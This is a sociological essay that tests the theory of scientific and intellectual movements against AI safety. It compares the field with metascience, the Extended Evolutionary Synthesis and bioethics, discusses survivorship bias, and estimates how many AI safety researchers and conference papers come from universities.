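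Safety researchers outside AI companies face much the same difficulty. If they can't show that a system is dangerous, it may be safe, or they may not have seen enough of it. Whoever controls the data may have an interest in the answer, and can then point to a lack of proof that they helped to cause. Frickel and Gross missed this by treating data simply as a resource.

### Foundation money and new rules for research

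The closest match to AI safety is probably metascience, the use of scientific methods to study and improve science. It grew quickly in the 2010s, after researchers tried to repeat published experiments and often failed. Newspapers reported that other scientists could reproduce only about a third of experiments in psychology and fewer than a fifth in cancer biology.

Fraud and unrepeatable results had embarrassed scientists for decades without changing much before a group of reformers, including the psychologist Brian Nosek, organised around the problem. Funders refused Nosek's early proposals, according to *Metascience, or, a Crisis is a Terrible Thing to Waste* (2022), a blog post about an essay by Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu, but the Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, then provided $5.25 million. The resulting nonprofit, the Center for Open Science, became one of the movement's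 main organisations. One official at the foundation allocated more than $60 million to metascience from 2012 onwards.

The sociologists David Peterson and Aaron Panofsky have studied these reformers as a social movement within science. In *Self-correction in science* (2021), they reported that organisations created to improve science had received over $100 million in public and private money within five years. Journals and other scientific institutions were writing new rules to encourage or require transparency. The movement claimed to speak for all of science, but behavioural scientists, especially psychologists, had largely driven it.

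Peterson and Panofsky contacted all 189 members of the board of reviewing editors at the journal *Science* and interviewed 60 of them to find out how replication works in ordinary laboratories. Most were life scientists; 16 were physical scientists and 8 were social scientists. Hardly any repeated other people's experiments just to check them. A biochemist said, "We'd never replicate it for the purpose of replicating it." But the scientists often repeated parts of an experiment to build on it, changing the method freely until it worked. Many thought science corrects itself this way, because others would find a false result useless and gradually forget it.

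The reformers instead wanted faithful copies of the original experiment to test whether the claim is true. So they were changing the rules of science while many of its leading figures held a different view of how science corrects its mistakes. The editors Peterson and Panofsky interviewed were older and more eminent than most scientists, which might have given them privileges to defend. Peterson and Panofsky thought this was not a sufficient explanation for the editors' views, because those views agreed with other research on how replication works in practice.

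This case requires a change to Proposition 4, which places the people a movement has to win over in "an intellectual field or fields". Metascientists did well with funders, journalists and administrators, who can impose a rule on scientists without their agreement. Peterson and Panofsky (2021) observed in their commentary *Arguments against efficiency in science* that institutional and public audiences tend to see science in simple terms. If so, a simple message such as "most findings don't replicate" should persuade these audiences more easily than it would persuade a laboratory scientist who knows how fiddly experiments are.

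Simple messages can also have side effects. In another case that Maresca reviews, patients' organisations argued that the American government spent too little on certain diseases, and their efforts made dollars per death a new measure for allocating research money. As a result, diseases that kill many people received more funding, but stigmatised diseases received less.

A large private donor was important to both AI safety and metascience, and nonprofits did much of the organising. Both fields also mix research with reform. *What is critical metascience and why is it important?* distinguishes basic metascience, which studies how scientists work, from applied metascience, which tests improvements, and activist metascience, which tries to change norms and policies. It concludes that the activists set the agenda for the other two. One could divide AI safety in the same way, into people who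 study how models fail, people who build safeguards and people who campaign for rules, though it is less clear that the campaigners set the agenda there.

Metascientists could change what psychologists do by changing what journals require, because psychologists have to satisfy a journal to publish. AI safety doesn't have this leverage over AI companies, which don't need a journal's permission to release a model. The field has to find some other body that can make demands of companies, or persuade the companies directly.

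Metascience also complicates the idea of a movement outside the academy. *Fetzer Franklin Fund Metascience 2019 Symposium*, a report by Errington, Grasty and colleagues, lists seven of its nine authors at the Center for Open Science, but Nosek at the University of Virginia. A movement's best-known figure can evidently be a professor while most of the staff work for a nonprofit. AI safety has had a similar arrangement at times, as when Bostrom ran an Oxford institute with money from outside donors.

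### Professors whom opponents treated as activists

The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis is a good test of whether outside money and leadership are what make a movement political. If they are, a movement with tenured professors at its centre should be safe from political attack, and the tenured professors whom Veigl and colleagues interviewed were typical of this movement's members. They announced their programme in the usual scholarly way. A meeting in Austria in 2008 led to an edited book in 2010, and *Nature* ran a debate between supporters and opponents in 2014.

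Their opponents nevertheless used the language of public politics. One critical article called biologists' promotion of a central idea of the movement a "post-truth tendency within science". Jerry Coyne, a prominent evolutionary biologist whose blog has more than 30,000 subscribers, accused the researchers of advancing their careers by promoting the Templeton Foundation's agenda.

Veigl and colleagues explain that the "post-truth" label is so effective because it lets critics place a whole movement outside science, alongside climate denial and opposition to vaccines, without rebutting its arguments one at a time as scientific critics normally must. Evolutionary biologists have a particular reason to fear this association, since creationists have attacked their field for generations and some Christian media outlets presented the dispute as evidence against evolution.

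The movement's members responded partly as political campaigners would, by building websites, hiring science communicators and courting journalists. They also criticised colleagues on their own side who were too hostile at meetings or disrespectful in the press. Veigl and colleagues call the ideal member a "polite revolutionary", who wants to change the theory of evolution but insists that this is merely what scientists do. Even so, members called mainstream biologists dogmatic and authoritarian, an accusation that opponents of science also commonly make.

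Frickel and Gross wrote that SIMs "are rarely contentious in the same way that political activism is". Veigl and colleagues doubt that the two are so distinct. They propose that a field's public role helps determine how political a movement within it becomes and how much its members risk. This seems right, and it makes the distinction between movements inside and outside the academy less important than it first appears. Tenure protected the professors' salaries, and none lost a job, but it couldn't protect the movement's reputation. Members felt that the accusations made their field less attractive to younger researchers, so the attacks may have reduced recruitment.

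AI is at least as public a subject as evolution, so moving AI safety into universities probably wouldn't make it uncontroversial. The word "doomer" already lets critics avoid answering any particular argument, somewhat as "post-truth" did in biology. Safety researchers also face the polite revolutionary's dilemma. Describing their work as ordinary engineering may gain them colleagues but gives nobody a reason to slow down, while saying that the industry is heading for catastrophe makes it easier for opponents to dismiss them as activists.

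### Four points of comparison

The table compares the cases with AI safety. Its entries on pay are the roughest, because they are based mainly on the kinds of organisation members belonged to.

| Movement | Where members were paid | Whom they had to persuade | Who led | What counted as winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's studies and Asian American studies | Few paid posts at first, then new university programmes | University administrators and faculty | Political and intellectual outsiders | Degree programmes and a recognised discipline |
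| Strategic management | Business schools | Scholars in neighbouring fields | Business school professors | Admission as a serious research field |
| Ex-gay movement | Religious ministries and therapists' practices | Professional associations, then courts and the public | Religious activists and dissenting therapists | Official acceptance that orientation can change |
| Metascience | Universities and grant-funded nonprofits | Journals, funders and working scientists | Mainly psychologists and methodologists | New rules and habits across science |
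| Extended Evolutionary Synthesis | Universities | Evolutionary biologists | Tenured professors | A revised theory of evolution |
| AI safety | Nonprofits, AI companies and some universities | AI companies, governments and computer scientists | Outsiders first, later joined by professors and company staff | Advanced AI that does not cause serious harm |

AI safety is most like metascience in how its researchers are paid, except for those who work at AI companies. Their position is unusual but not quite unique. Once women's studies had its own programmes, its scholars were also paid by the institutions they criticised. But a university can employ a feminist critic of its curriculum without losing its main source of income, whereas an AI company that acted fully on the concerns of its most worried researchers might have to give up the product that funds their salaries.

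A movement may need to persuade very few people. The ex-gay movement concentrated on a handful of professional associations, because one association's statement could influence courts and legislatures across the country. AI safety likewise has a small number of companies to convince, and persuading one chief executive could matter more than persuading a thousand graduate students. SIM theory was not designed for this situation. Its Propositions 3 and 4 concern recruitment and resonance, which help a movement win over a large, scattered profession but are less useful for persuading five people who each have a strong financial reason to disagree.

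AI safety changed most in its leadership. It started with outsiders, as in Arthur's cases, and later gained leaders with the standing that Proposition 1 describes. Neither account covers the whole history, but the two can be combined. Outsiders with an independent source of support may be able to start a movement, and eminent insiders may then make it acceptable to people who would never have listened to the founders. Spitzer's reversal shows the risk of relying on very few such insiders.

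None of the cases closely matches AI safety in what counts as success. The other movements all wanted to change what a group of scholars or scientists taught, believed or did. AI safety aims for an outcome in the world, which its members could in principle achieve without any change in the discipline of computer science.

### Whether universities are the prize

In most of these cases, the movement was trying to win over universities or scientific bodies. Even the ex-gay activists, who had their own churches and associations, wanted the American Psychological Association to say they were right. For AI safety, universities are better described as a means of changing what AI companies do. A professor of AI safety is useful because they can train students and speak freely. But if every computer science department had one and the companies carried on as before, few people in the field would think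 they had succeeded.

Universities could still be very important in persuading officials to act. Maresca explains that judges care about scientific consensus because their rulings set precedents, and courts may have to reopen old cases if the science behind a ruling changes. Legislators care about it because they don't want to base laws on claims that will look foolish in a few years. Officials deciding whether to restrict AI companies have similar worries, and agreement among independent academic experts about the danger would reassure them more than a report from a nonprofit whose donors already believed in it.

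This gives AI safety a reason to seek admission to the academy, as strategic management did, but for a different purpose. Strategy scholars wanted their colleagues' respect more or less for its own sake, whereas safety advocates need academic respect because third parties rely on it. Academic growth of the wrong kind would therefore do them little good. A hundred new posts in interpretability would strengthen the field's research, but they would do little to persuade a sceptical legislator if the people who held them took no view on whether advanced AI was dangerous.

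People in AI safety have different goals. Some researchers want computer scientists to take up a neglected set of problems, such as how to make a capable system pursue the goals its designers intended. SIM theory suits this group well because they are trying to change a field's ideas. Others mainly want companies to build AI more slowly or governments to regulate it, and they use research as evidence for that purpose, much as the activists in Maresca's study did. SIM theory covers only the part of their work that involves winning scientists' support. Many people do both, so it is easier to divide the movement by its goals than by its members, and to ask who has the power to grant each goal.

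## Whether the theory reads success backward into causes

Women's studies, strategic management and metascience all lasted long enough for scholars to study how they survived. Many other attempts to start a field must have collapsed before anyone studied them. This makes it easy to select on the outcome, which means looking mainly at successful cases and mistaking what they share for the cause of their success. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* mentions a 2018 New York Times article that broke down the morning habits of 300 "high achievers", including when they woke up. Without knowing when low achievers woke up, nobody can tell whether early rising contributed to the high achievers' success.

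Social movement research, on which Frickel and Gross modelled their theory, has the same problem. The sociologist Fabio Rojas (2016), in *bias in social movement research*, complained that his colleagues mostly study movements that mobilise people, get what they want and come from the left. He named Kathleen Blee, who had studied a random sample of movements around Pittsburgh, as one of the exceptions.

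### A hundred imaginary movements

Suppose 100 groups try to start a scientific movement. Sixty have a rich patron, and 12 of those succeed. The other 40 have no patron, and 8 of those succeed. The success rate is 20% either way, so patrons make no difference. But a sociologist who studies only the 20 successes will find that 12 of them, or 60%, had a patron, and may well conclude that movements need patrons. The figure is 60% only because 60% of all the groups that tried had a patron.

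In another hypothetical case, patrons do matter. Only 30 groups have a patron, and 12 of those (40%) succeed. Of the 70 groups without a patron, 8 (about 11%) succeed. The sociologist who studies only the 20 successes sees the same thing as before, 12 with patrons and 8 without. The same 20 successes could even occur if patrons did harm.

| Effect of patrons | Successes among groups with a patron | Successes among groups without | Share of successes with a patron | Share of failures with a patron |
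|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 60 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 60% | 60% |
| Helpful | 12 of 30 (40%) | 8 of 70 (11%) | 60% | 23% |
| Harmful | 12 of 80 (15%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 60% | 85% |

A sociologist who starts from the successes can tell these worlds apart only by looking at the failures. A representative sample of the 80 failures would be enough, because it would show roughly what share of them had patrons.

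Real arguments about funding often lack this information. *Turning risk appetite into impact*, an essay on philanthropy, praises Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, who put nearly all his budget into a field so new that he had to name it himself, in 1938, as "molecular biology". By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel Prizes, and 15 of the winners had received Rockefeller money. The essay encourages AI's philanthropists to be as bold. How strongly Weaver's record supports that advice depends on how many biologists without Rockefeller money did comparably good work, and on how many other foundations, which nobody writes essays about, put everything into an equally new field and got nothing.

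### Failures that historians remember

Frickel and Gross studied failed movements as well as successful ones. They promise "positive and negative cases" in their abstract, and their examples include psychologism in German philosophy and T. H. Morgan's fruit-fly genetics. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, an essay by the philosopher Daniel Little, notes that they deliberately stressed failed movements because failures help us think about what might have happened otherwise.

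But Frickel and Gross wrote that they were "illustrating" their arguments with these cases, which is different from testing them. A test would need a representative sample of failed movements, and historians tend to remember the ones that came close to succeeding, such as psychologism, which had professors on its side and which German philosophers fought over for years. A movement of three lecturers who wrote a manifesto and gave up after eighteen months would leave hardly any record for historians to find.

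Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, examined a similar problem in research on fads, which often follows practices that became popular and then faded. Using simulations and the New York Times text archive, they showed that leaving out practices that never caught on biases estimates of what drives popularity. By the same reasoning, adding a few movements that rose and then fell doesn't fix the problem in the theory of SIMs.

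Proposition 1 concerns how movements start, so testing it requires another kind of missing case, fields in which eminent people complained and no movement followed. According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross took grievance to be a universal prerequisite of the collective action from which SIMs emerge. They may be right, but eminent scholars complain about their fields all the time. If such complaints are just as common in fields where no movement starts, they can't explain why a movement starts in one field and not in another.

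A well-chosen failure can still be very informative, as the history of bioethics shows. Luke Muehlhauser, who had interviewed Frickel in 2014, later studied the growth of young fields for Open Philanthropy. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) describes how heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised ethical questions that American doctors preferred not to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up instead, with money from funders including the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one.

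A comparison with Europe shows that new technology was not enough to make bioethicists leading authorities in the United States, though anyone who looked only at that country might credit the technology, the scandals or the foundations. Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, pointed out that new medical techniques were just as disruptive in Europe, where bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. European medical societies had kept control of medical ethics, while the American Medical Association had left such questions to each doctor's conscience from 1903 through the 1970s, so American officials and courts had to look elsewhere for advice. Europe and America differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove Baker right.

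The foundations' money also looks less decisive. Muehlhauser concluded that the funders did most of "the obvious things" to build a field and "got lucky" in how large an effect they had.

### Which came first

Even a complete list of failures would show only that patrons and success go together, which could be because success attracts patrons. Similarly, a movement's leaders may be eminent because the movement did well. Morgan looks far more eminent in hindsight than he did when he began his work on fruit flies, because it won him a Nobel Prize in 1933, and Garfinkel owes most of his fame to ethnomethodology. A historian testing Proposition 1 has to find out what colleagues thought of the founders at the start.

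Frickel and Gross saw part of this difficulty. According to *R5*, they accepted that a movement can change its own opportunity structure, though they thought the structure was mostly outside its control. But their propositions cover only how status and resources affect a movement.

Dates can sometimes show whether support helped cause a movement's success or was attracted by it. Weaver's grants came on average about two decades before the prizes, so the prizes can't have attracted the grants. Dates are less helpful in AI safety. The largest donors and the eminent computer scientists arrived when the field was already more than a decade old, and then helped it grow, which attracted more donors and computer scientists. It is hard to say how much of the later growth any one of them caused.

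### Resonance and "other things being equal"

Proposition 4, on framing, is informative only if someone can tell whether a frame resonates without knowing whether the movement succeeded. Otherwise "resonant" just means "successful". For example, supporters of the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis told a historical story about themselves. A sociologist could praise that story for linking new ideas to a respected tradition if the movement succeeds, or say that biologists found it self-serving if the movement fades.

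This is a problem with how people apply the proposition. To fix it, one could show a movement's manifesto to a sample of scientists in the field, record their reactions, and check ten years later whether the movement had succeeded.

The propositions' qualifier, "other things being equal", is a bigger problem. The Extended Synthesis had tenured professors and a large grant, and it still hasn't won over its field. A defender of the theory can answer that other things weren't equal, because the Templeton Foundation was controversial and creationists were watching. That may well be true, but Frickel and Gross didn't list the other things in advance, so a defender can always find one afterwards that wasn't equal.

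Some of the supporting claims make this even easier. In *R5*'s summary, secure academic posts help a movement succeed, but so does a shortage of jobs, because it breeds dissent. A researcher can therefore explain a movement's success by its members' posts if jobs were plentiful, or by young scholars' grievances if they were scarce. Both claims can be true, since scarcity might help a movement start and abundance might help it last. To test this, a researcher would have to say beforehand which stage a movement was in.

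Using the phrase "other things being equal" is not enough reason to reject the theory, because medical claims need it too. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, other things being equal, though many smokers never get it. But epidemiologists have data on so many people that they can compare smokers with non-smokers of the same age and occupation, which makes other things roughly equal in practice. Frickel and Gross had a few dozen case studies at most. They maintained, as *R5* records, that researchers can test the theory because they can measure, "however crudely", both the social ties within a movement and its success or failure. This reply is fair in principle, but it does not include such a test.

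### Leaving out whether the ideas are true

Frickel and Gross also set aside whether a movement's ideas are true. This can mislead, as the imaginary movements show. In the world where patrons seem to help, 12 of the 30 groups with a patron succeed, as do 8 of the 70 without one. Suppose that 40 of the 100 groups have strong ideas, that half of these succeed whether or not anyone funds them, and that all the groups with weak ideas fail. If patrons are fairly good judges, they might back 24 of the strong groups and 6 of the weak ones. Then 12 of the 30 funded groups and 8 of the 70 unfunded ones succeed, just as before, even though funding had no effect. A sociologist who refuses to consider the quality of ideas can't detect this.

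There are decent reasons for the refusal. People usually decide which idea was true after one side has won, so using an idea's truth to explain its victory can also be reading success backward. False beliefs can also survive for purely social reasons. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) presents a mathematical model of promotion in which tenured scientists decide who gets tenure. If those scientists show some favouritism towards candidates who share their beliefs, a discipline may never settle on the true theory.

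Experiments on popularity suggest a more hopeful view. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* reanalysed past studies in which people chose between options after seeing misleading information that made the worse ones look popular. In every study, the better options became more popular over time. In a new experiment with many more choices, the better option eventually became the most popular in every trial. So quality can overcome a bad start, at least when people can judge it for themselves. In AI safety they often can't, because nobody can try out a dangerous future system to see whether the warnings were right. Social influence might therefore matter more there than in the experiments.

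A reasonable compromise would be for the theory to consider the evidence for a movement's ideas, but not whether those ideas are true. A researcher could ask how strong the movement's case looked to competent outsiders at the time, and apply the same standard to movements that won and those that lost. This would fit Frickel's own later view that a good new idea is necessary but not sufficient for success. If he is right, the theory should include the quality of the idea.

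### Conditions without mechanisms

Little objects that the theory lists favourable conditions but hardly explains how they produce a result. He likens Frickel and Gross's approach to Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which compares France, Russia and China to find the conditions under which revolutions occur. Like Skocpol, Frickel and Gross look for shared conditions that make an outcome more or less likely. They call for precise mechanisms, but Little finds "very little discussion of concrete mechanisms" in their article.

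He does credit them with sketching some mechanisms. For example, a grievance makes people psychologically ready to join something new, and an advocate with an influential post can win over nearby colleagues. These mechanisms all run between institutions and individuals, and none describes how one organisation affects another.

This is a serious gap for AI safety. A donor might pay a nonprofit to develop a test for dangerous abilities, and a company might adopt the test because a government has started asking about such abilities. The important steps here happen between organisations, and no one needs to be recruited.

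Mechanisms also help when there are few cases to compare. If money helps a movement by paying people to work on it, hiring should follow a grant and new research should follow the hiring. A historian can check this order of events within a single movement. If the research was already growing before the money arrived, the grant looks less important. Frickel's book on genetic toxicology includes this sort of detail, such as dates and membership figures, but the general theory doesn't specify which sequences to expect.

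### What 56,540 new ideas add

Frickel conceded much of the statistical problem in 2014, when he told Muehlhauser that the case study method "by design" doesn't produce generalisable knowledge, because it aims at a rich account of one instance. He admired how scholars of protest had used newspaper archives to record thousands of protests and code each one for its type, size and length, whether it turned violent and how the authorities responded. Frickel wanted similar long-run data on SIMs, but hadn't yet found a way to identify them systematically. He thought publication records and software for finding topics in texts might help.

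Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, did something close to this for ideas. They used software to pick out phrases that stood for concepts from the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles in the Web of Science, a large index of scholarly journals. They kept the 56,540 that first appeared in 1993 or later, such as "dark energy", "queer theory" and "smartphone", and followed them until 2016. Their data covered both ideas that became famous and ideas that hardly anyone used again. An idea appeared in about 21 articles in an average year, but the most successful reached 4,703.

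For each idea in each year, they measured six conditions and used them to predict how many articles would mention the idea the following year. They allowed for the idea's age, its academic field, the prestige of the journals and other factors. The table shows the change in the number of articles associated with a rise in each condition of one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference.

| Condition | Change in articles the next year |
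|---|---|
| Authors keep using the idea alongside the same established concepts | +53% |
| Those concepts belong to a closely related body of research | +25% |
| Those concepts are prominent ones | +15% |
| The authors have a central place in networks of collaboration | +5% |
| The same authors keep publishing on the idea | +2% |
| The authors have mostly worked with one another | −15% |

The results give the theory mixed support. Cheng and colleagues drew on Frickel and Gross for the hypothesis that an idea needs persistent champions, but found that such champions mattered very little. The authors' prominence mattered only slightly more. This doesn't refute Proposition 1, which concerns how movements start, but it gives little support to the belief that eminent backers carry an idea to success. Fit with existing research mattered far more, which gives some support to Proposition 4. They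 measured this fit before they counted the later articles, so "resonance" in their study isn't just another word for success. They had no measure of grants or jobs, so the study can't test most of Proposition 2.

Cheng and colleagues measured an idea's consistency by comparing the concepts that accompanied it in one year with those that accompanied it the year before. This makes rare ideas look less consistent, because the concepts around an idea vary more by chance when it appears in three articles a year than when it appears in 900. "Gene ontology", a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, first appeared in 1999 and was in 907 articles a year by 2016. Its consistency score rose from 0.51 to 0.98 over that period, and some of this rise probably came from the term's popularity.

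Likewise, all 11 authors who used the term in 1999 had written one article together, but the 6,154 who used it in 2016 couldn't all have collaborated. A popular idea will therefore tend to have authors who don't know one another. Cheng and colleagues didn't control for how many articles already used an idea in the current year. Their results held up when they looked two and three years ahead, but popular ideas tend to stay popular, so success may still be producing some of the conditions that seem to predict it.

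The sample also leaves out the earliest failures, because it includes only ideas that had already got into print. *Bias and Causality in Science*, a chapter in a textbook on the science of science, describes this as a general survivorship bias in the field. The omission is especially a problem for AI safety, where many early ideas appeared in forum posts and nonprofit reports that a journal index would miss. The sample also tracks ideas, which can spread without a movement. Scholars started writing about smartphones, for example, without anyone having to organise against resistance.

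### AI safety as an unfinished case

It is too early to classify AI safety as a success or a failure in a comparison of the two. A sociologist in 2010 would have seen a small nonprofit, an Oxford institute and a forum, and might have classified the field as a failure. Today the same sociologist would probably call it a success, judging by its followers and institutions. Veigl and colleagues declined to predict how the dispute over the Extended Synthesis would end, and similar caution seems wise here.

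The field's growth is also hard to explain because staff, papers and money all increased while AI systems were improving very quickly. In the 2017 study, Muehlhauser separated growth caused by deliberate movement-building from growth caused by outside events, and found that the contribution of each varies hugely between fields. AI progress was an enormous outside event for AI safety, and donors and recruits who saw capable systems arrive may have needed little persuading.

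AI progress can't explain the field's origin, however, because MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong all existed before the rapid advances of the 2010s. It also doesn't easily explain where the field grew. People everywhere could see the same systems, yet the organisations that shaped AI safety are mostly in the United States and Britain. Differences in donors, universities and local networks, the conditions that Frickel and Gross emphasised, are a plausible reason. But the leading AI companies are concentrated in the same two countries, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

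AI ethics would make a useful comparison with AI safety because it faced the same advances in AI but had mostly different patrons and recruiting grounds. If the two fields grew at much the same pace, AI progress probably explains most of the growth in both. If their paces differed a lot, organisation and money become more likely explanations.

None of this would show whether AI safety has reduced the risk from AI, which is the success its members care about most. The theory can at best help explain the field's growth, and a field can double in size while the danger grows faster. If no catastrophe happens, people will disagree about whether safety research prevented it or the danger was small all along. We can observe only one world, so no list of failed movements can settle that disagreement.

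### The failures someone would have to collect

Some people close to AI safety have already looked at failures. Muehlhauser's study included cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, the attempt to build machines out of individual molecules. He thought hostility from neighbouring scientists had plausibly stunted both, partly because their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and disparaged those scientists. AI safety also had a popular forum before it had much technical research, and plenty of friction with AI researchers, but it grew anyway. Cryonics may have stalled simply because no one has revived a frozen person.

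*Why do social movements fail* (NunoSempere, 2019) treats the Spanish Enlightenment as a failed counterpart to effective altruism, and General Semantics, a movement that lasted from 1938 to 2003, as a counterpart to the rationalist community. Comparisons like these are useful for generating ideas, but they can't supply success rates, because the researchers chose cases that resembled a movement they already had in mind. Muehlhauser also chose cases partly for the quality of the available sources, which favours movements big enough to leave some.

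A proper test would begin with a list of attempts that somebody drew up without knowing how they turned out. Foundations have such lists in their files of grant applications, including the rejected ones. Applicants who narrowly won funding should otherwise be similar to those who narrowly missed it, so if the funded groups did much better afterwards, the money probably helped. Old workshop programmes and registers of new nonprofits could add attempts by groups that never applied to a foundation.

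For each attempt, researchers would need to record the founders' standing, the money, the access to recruits and the strength of the evidence at the start and every few years afterwards. They would also have to decide beforehand how to measure success, and measure survival, acceptance by sceptics and influence on companies or governments separately. The list of attempts would have to be long, because if patrons raised the chance of success from 20% to 30%, a study would need roughly 300 movements with patrons and 300 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. To test Proposition 1, researchers would also need fields where eminent people complained and no movement formed, and these leave no grant applications.

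Two kinds of movement would be easy to miss. Frickel and Gross raised the possibility of "stealth" SIMs, which pursue change while stressing continuity and cooperation. If one succeeds, its field may seem to have changed by itself, and if it fails, no one notices. The other kind has stalled but still has a website and a few loyal members. A researcher has to decide in advance how many years of inactivity count as failure, or these cases will end up in whichever category suits the argument.

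AI safety might be a better place than most to start, because so much of it happened online. People on LessWrong and similar forums have proposed research programmes, institutes and training schemes. Many came to nothing, but the posts are often still there, with their dates and the first reactions to them. A researcher could take every proposal from a given year, rate its backers and reception from the comments alone, and only then find out what became of it. All these proposals would have faced the same progress in AI, so that progress couldn't explain why one succeeded and another failed.

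## Counts of people and papers: how far AI safety really lies outside universities

AI safety began outside universities, but that doesn't show where people work on it today. In 2025, universities employed about a fifth of the technical researchers at organisations identified with the field. Yet in a comparison of leading universities and companies, the universities wrote nearly two-thirds of the safety papers, while the companies' papers had more influence. Where researchers work matters to the theory because Frickel and Gross made secure academic posts a condition of a movement's success.

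### Staff at safety organisations

The usual source for the size of the AI safety field is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post. Its author listed organisations working in the field and estimated the number of full-time equivalent staff (FTEs) at each. The first version gave 620 FTEs for technical research and 489 for non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 the same author had estimated 300 and 100.

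The technical list included the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. After a reader pointed this out, the author replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. The corrected technical total is 604.

The post doesn't give a figure for universities, but anyone can work one out from the list. These are the active groups that belong to a university:

| University | Groups on the list | FTEs |
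|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Center for Human-Compatible AI (10), Jacob Steinhardt's group (9), Dawn Song (5) | 24 |
| Stanford | Center for AI Safety | 20 |
| MIT | Algorithmic Alignment Group (10), Max Tegmark's group (5) | 15 |
| Cambridge | David Krueger's group | 15 |
| Northeastern | David Bau's group | 12 |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Sharon Li | 10 |
| Peking | Yaodong Yang | 10 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Vincent Conitzer | 8 |
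| Harvard | AI Safety Student Team | 5 |
| New York University | He He's group | 4 |
| Massachusetts Amherst | Scott Niekum | 4 |
| George Washington | Shi Feng's group | 3 |
| Louisville | Roman Yampolskiy | 1 |
| **Total** | | **131** |

Universities account for 131 of the 604, or 22%. Borderline cases hardly change this share. It falls to 21% without the Harvard team, which is a student group, and rises to 23% with ACS, a small group with ties to Charles University in Prague. Krueger's move to Montreal doesn't affect the count, because the new post is also at a university.

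Of the other 473 FTEs, 90 are at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 51 are at two British government bodies. The remaining 332, more than half of the technical total, are at nonprofits or smaller companies, or work independently.

Universities have an even smaller share of the non-technical work. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two Cambridge centres and a Stanford institute together have 53 of the 489 FTEs, or 11%. That figure may be too high, because the larger Cambridge centre accounts for 25 of the 53, and a member of its staff commented that perhaps only a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very advanced AI.

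### Who the headcount misses

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI raised a more serious objection. The list covers people at self-described AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do the same work without the label. The researcher also thought the list's figure of 10 FTEs for the Berkeley centre was much too low and put the number at about 18.

Correcting that one row raises the universities' share only to 23%. If every university row were too low by the same proportion, universities would have about 236 of 709 FTEs, or a third. Universities would reach half only if the list were missing about 340 academics. A gap that large is conceivable, because another reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years keep rising as more people are identified, and guessed that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than the current one.

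But the list probably misses company staff too. The author worked from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what they called an intuitive guess. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

The result depends more on which company employees are included. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs) "in some sense" work on alignment in companies' post-training teams, which adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. Adding 500 people to the company side lowers the universities' share to 12%. It would be wrong to count them all as members of a safety movement, though, because companies also use post-training to make their products pleasant and useful.

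Arb Research estimates that, at each of the five large companies it covers, the teams the company itself calls safety teams make up less than 5% of staff.

### Papers at the main conferences

Someone who works on safety in an ordinary computer science department may not appear on any list of organisations but will still publish papers. A public database compiled in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. It does not include NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

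The compilers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and choose one of four labels:

- AI safety, meaning work on the most advanced models and on misalignment, where a system pursues aims its designers didn't intend
- truthfulness, reliability and explanation
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The count rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%).

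The compilers then searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to at least one of these. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers they could retrieve (16%) did. They think the search missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would add fewer than 20 papers.

This strongly supports the Berkeley researcher's objection. About 800 safety papers in 2026 came from people with no visible link to the organisations where a headcount would start. Many of these people are presumably academics, since the search covered Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but some must be engineers at other companies. The database doesn't separate the two groups.

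It is less clear that these authors belong to the movement. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers are on four topics: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness, which means resisting inputs designed to fool a model (298), and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Few papers are on topics that make little sense without a worry about losing control of AI, with 34 on scheming and deception, 27 on the theory of how agents reason, and 9 on "control", which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Some of this work appears mainly in workshops, reports and forum posts, which the database does not include.

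The count of safety papers depends heavily on how safety is defined. *The state of global AI safety research*, by ETO, a research group at Georgetown, counts about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. The conference database has 114 safety papers for 2019 to 2022. ETO searched far more publications, but it also included subjects such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Under this broad definition the field looks academic, with Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers of articles.

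### Papers and citations

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper.

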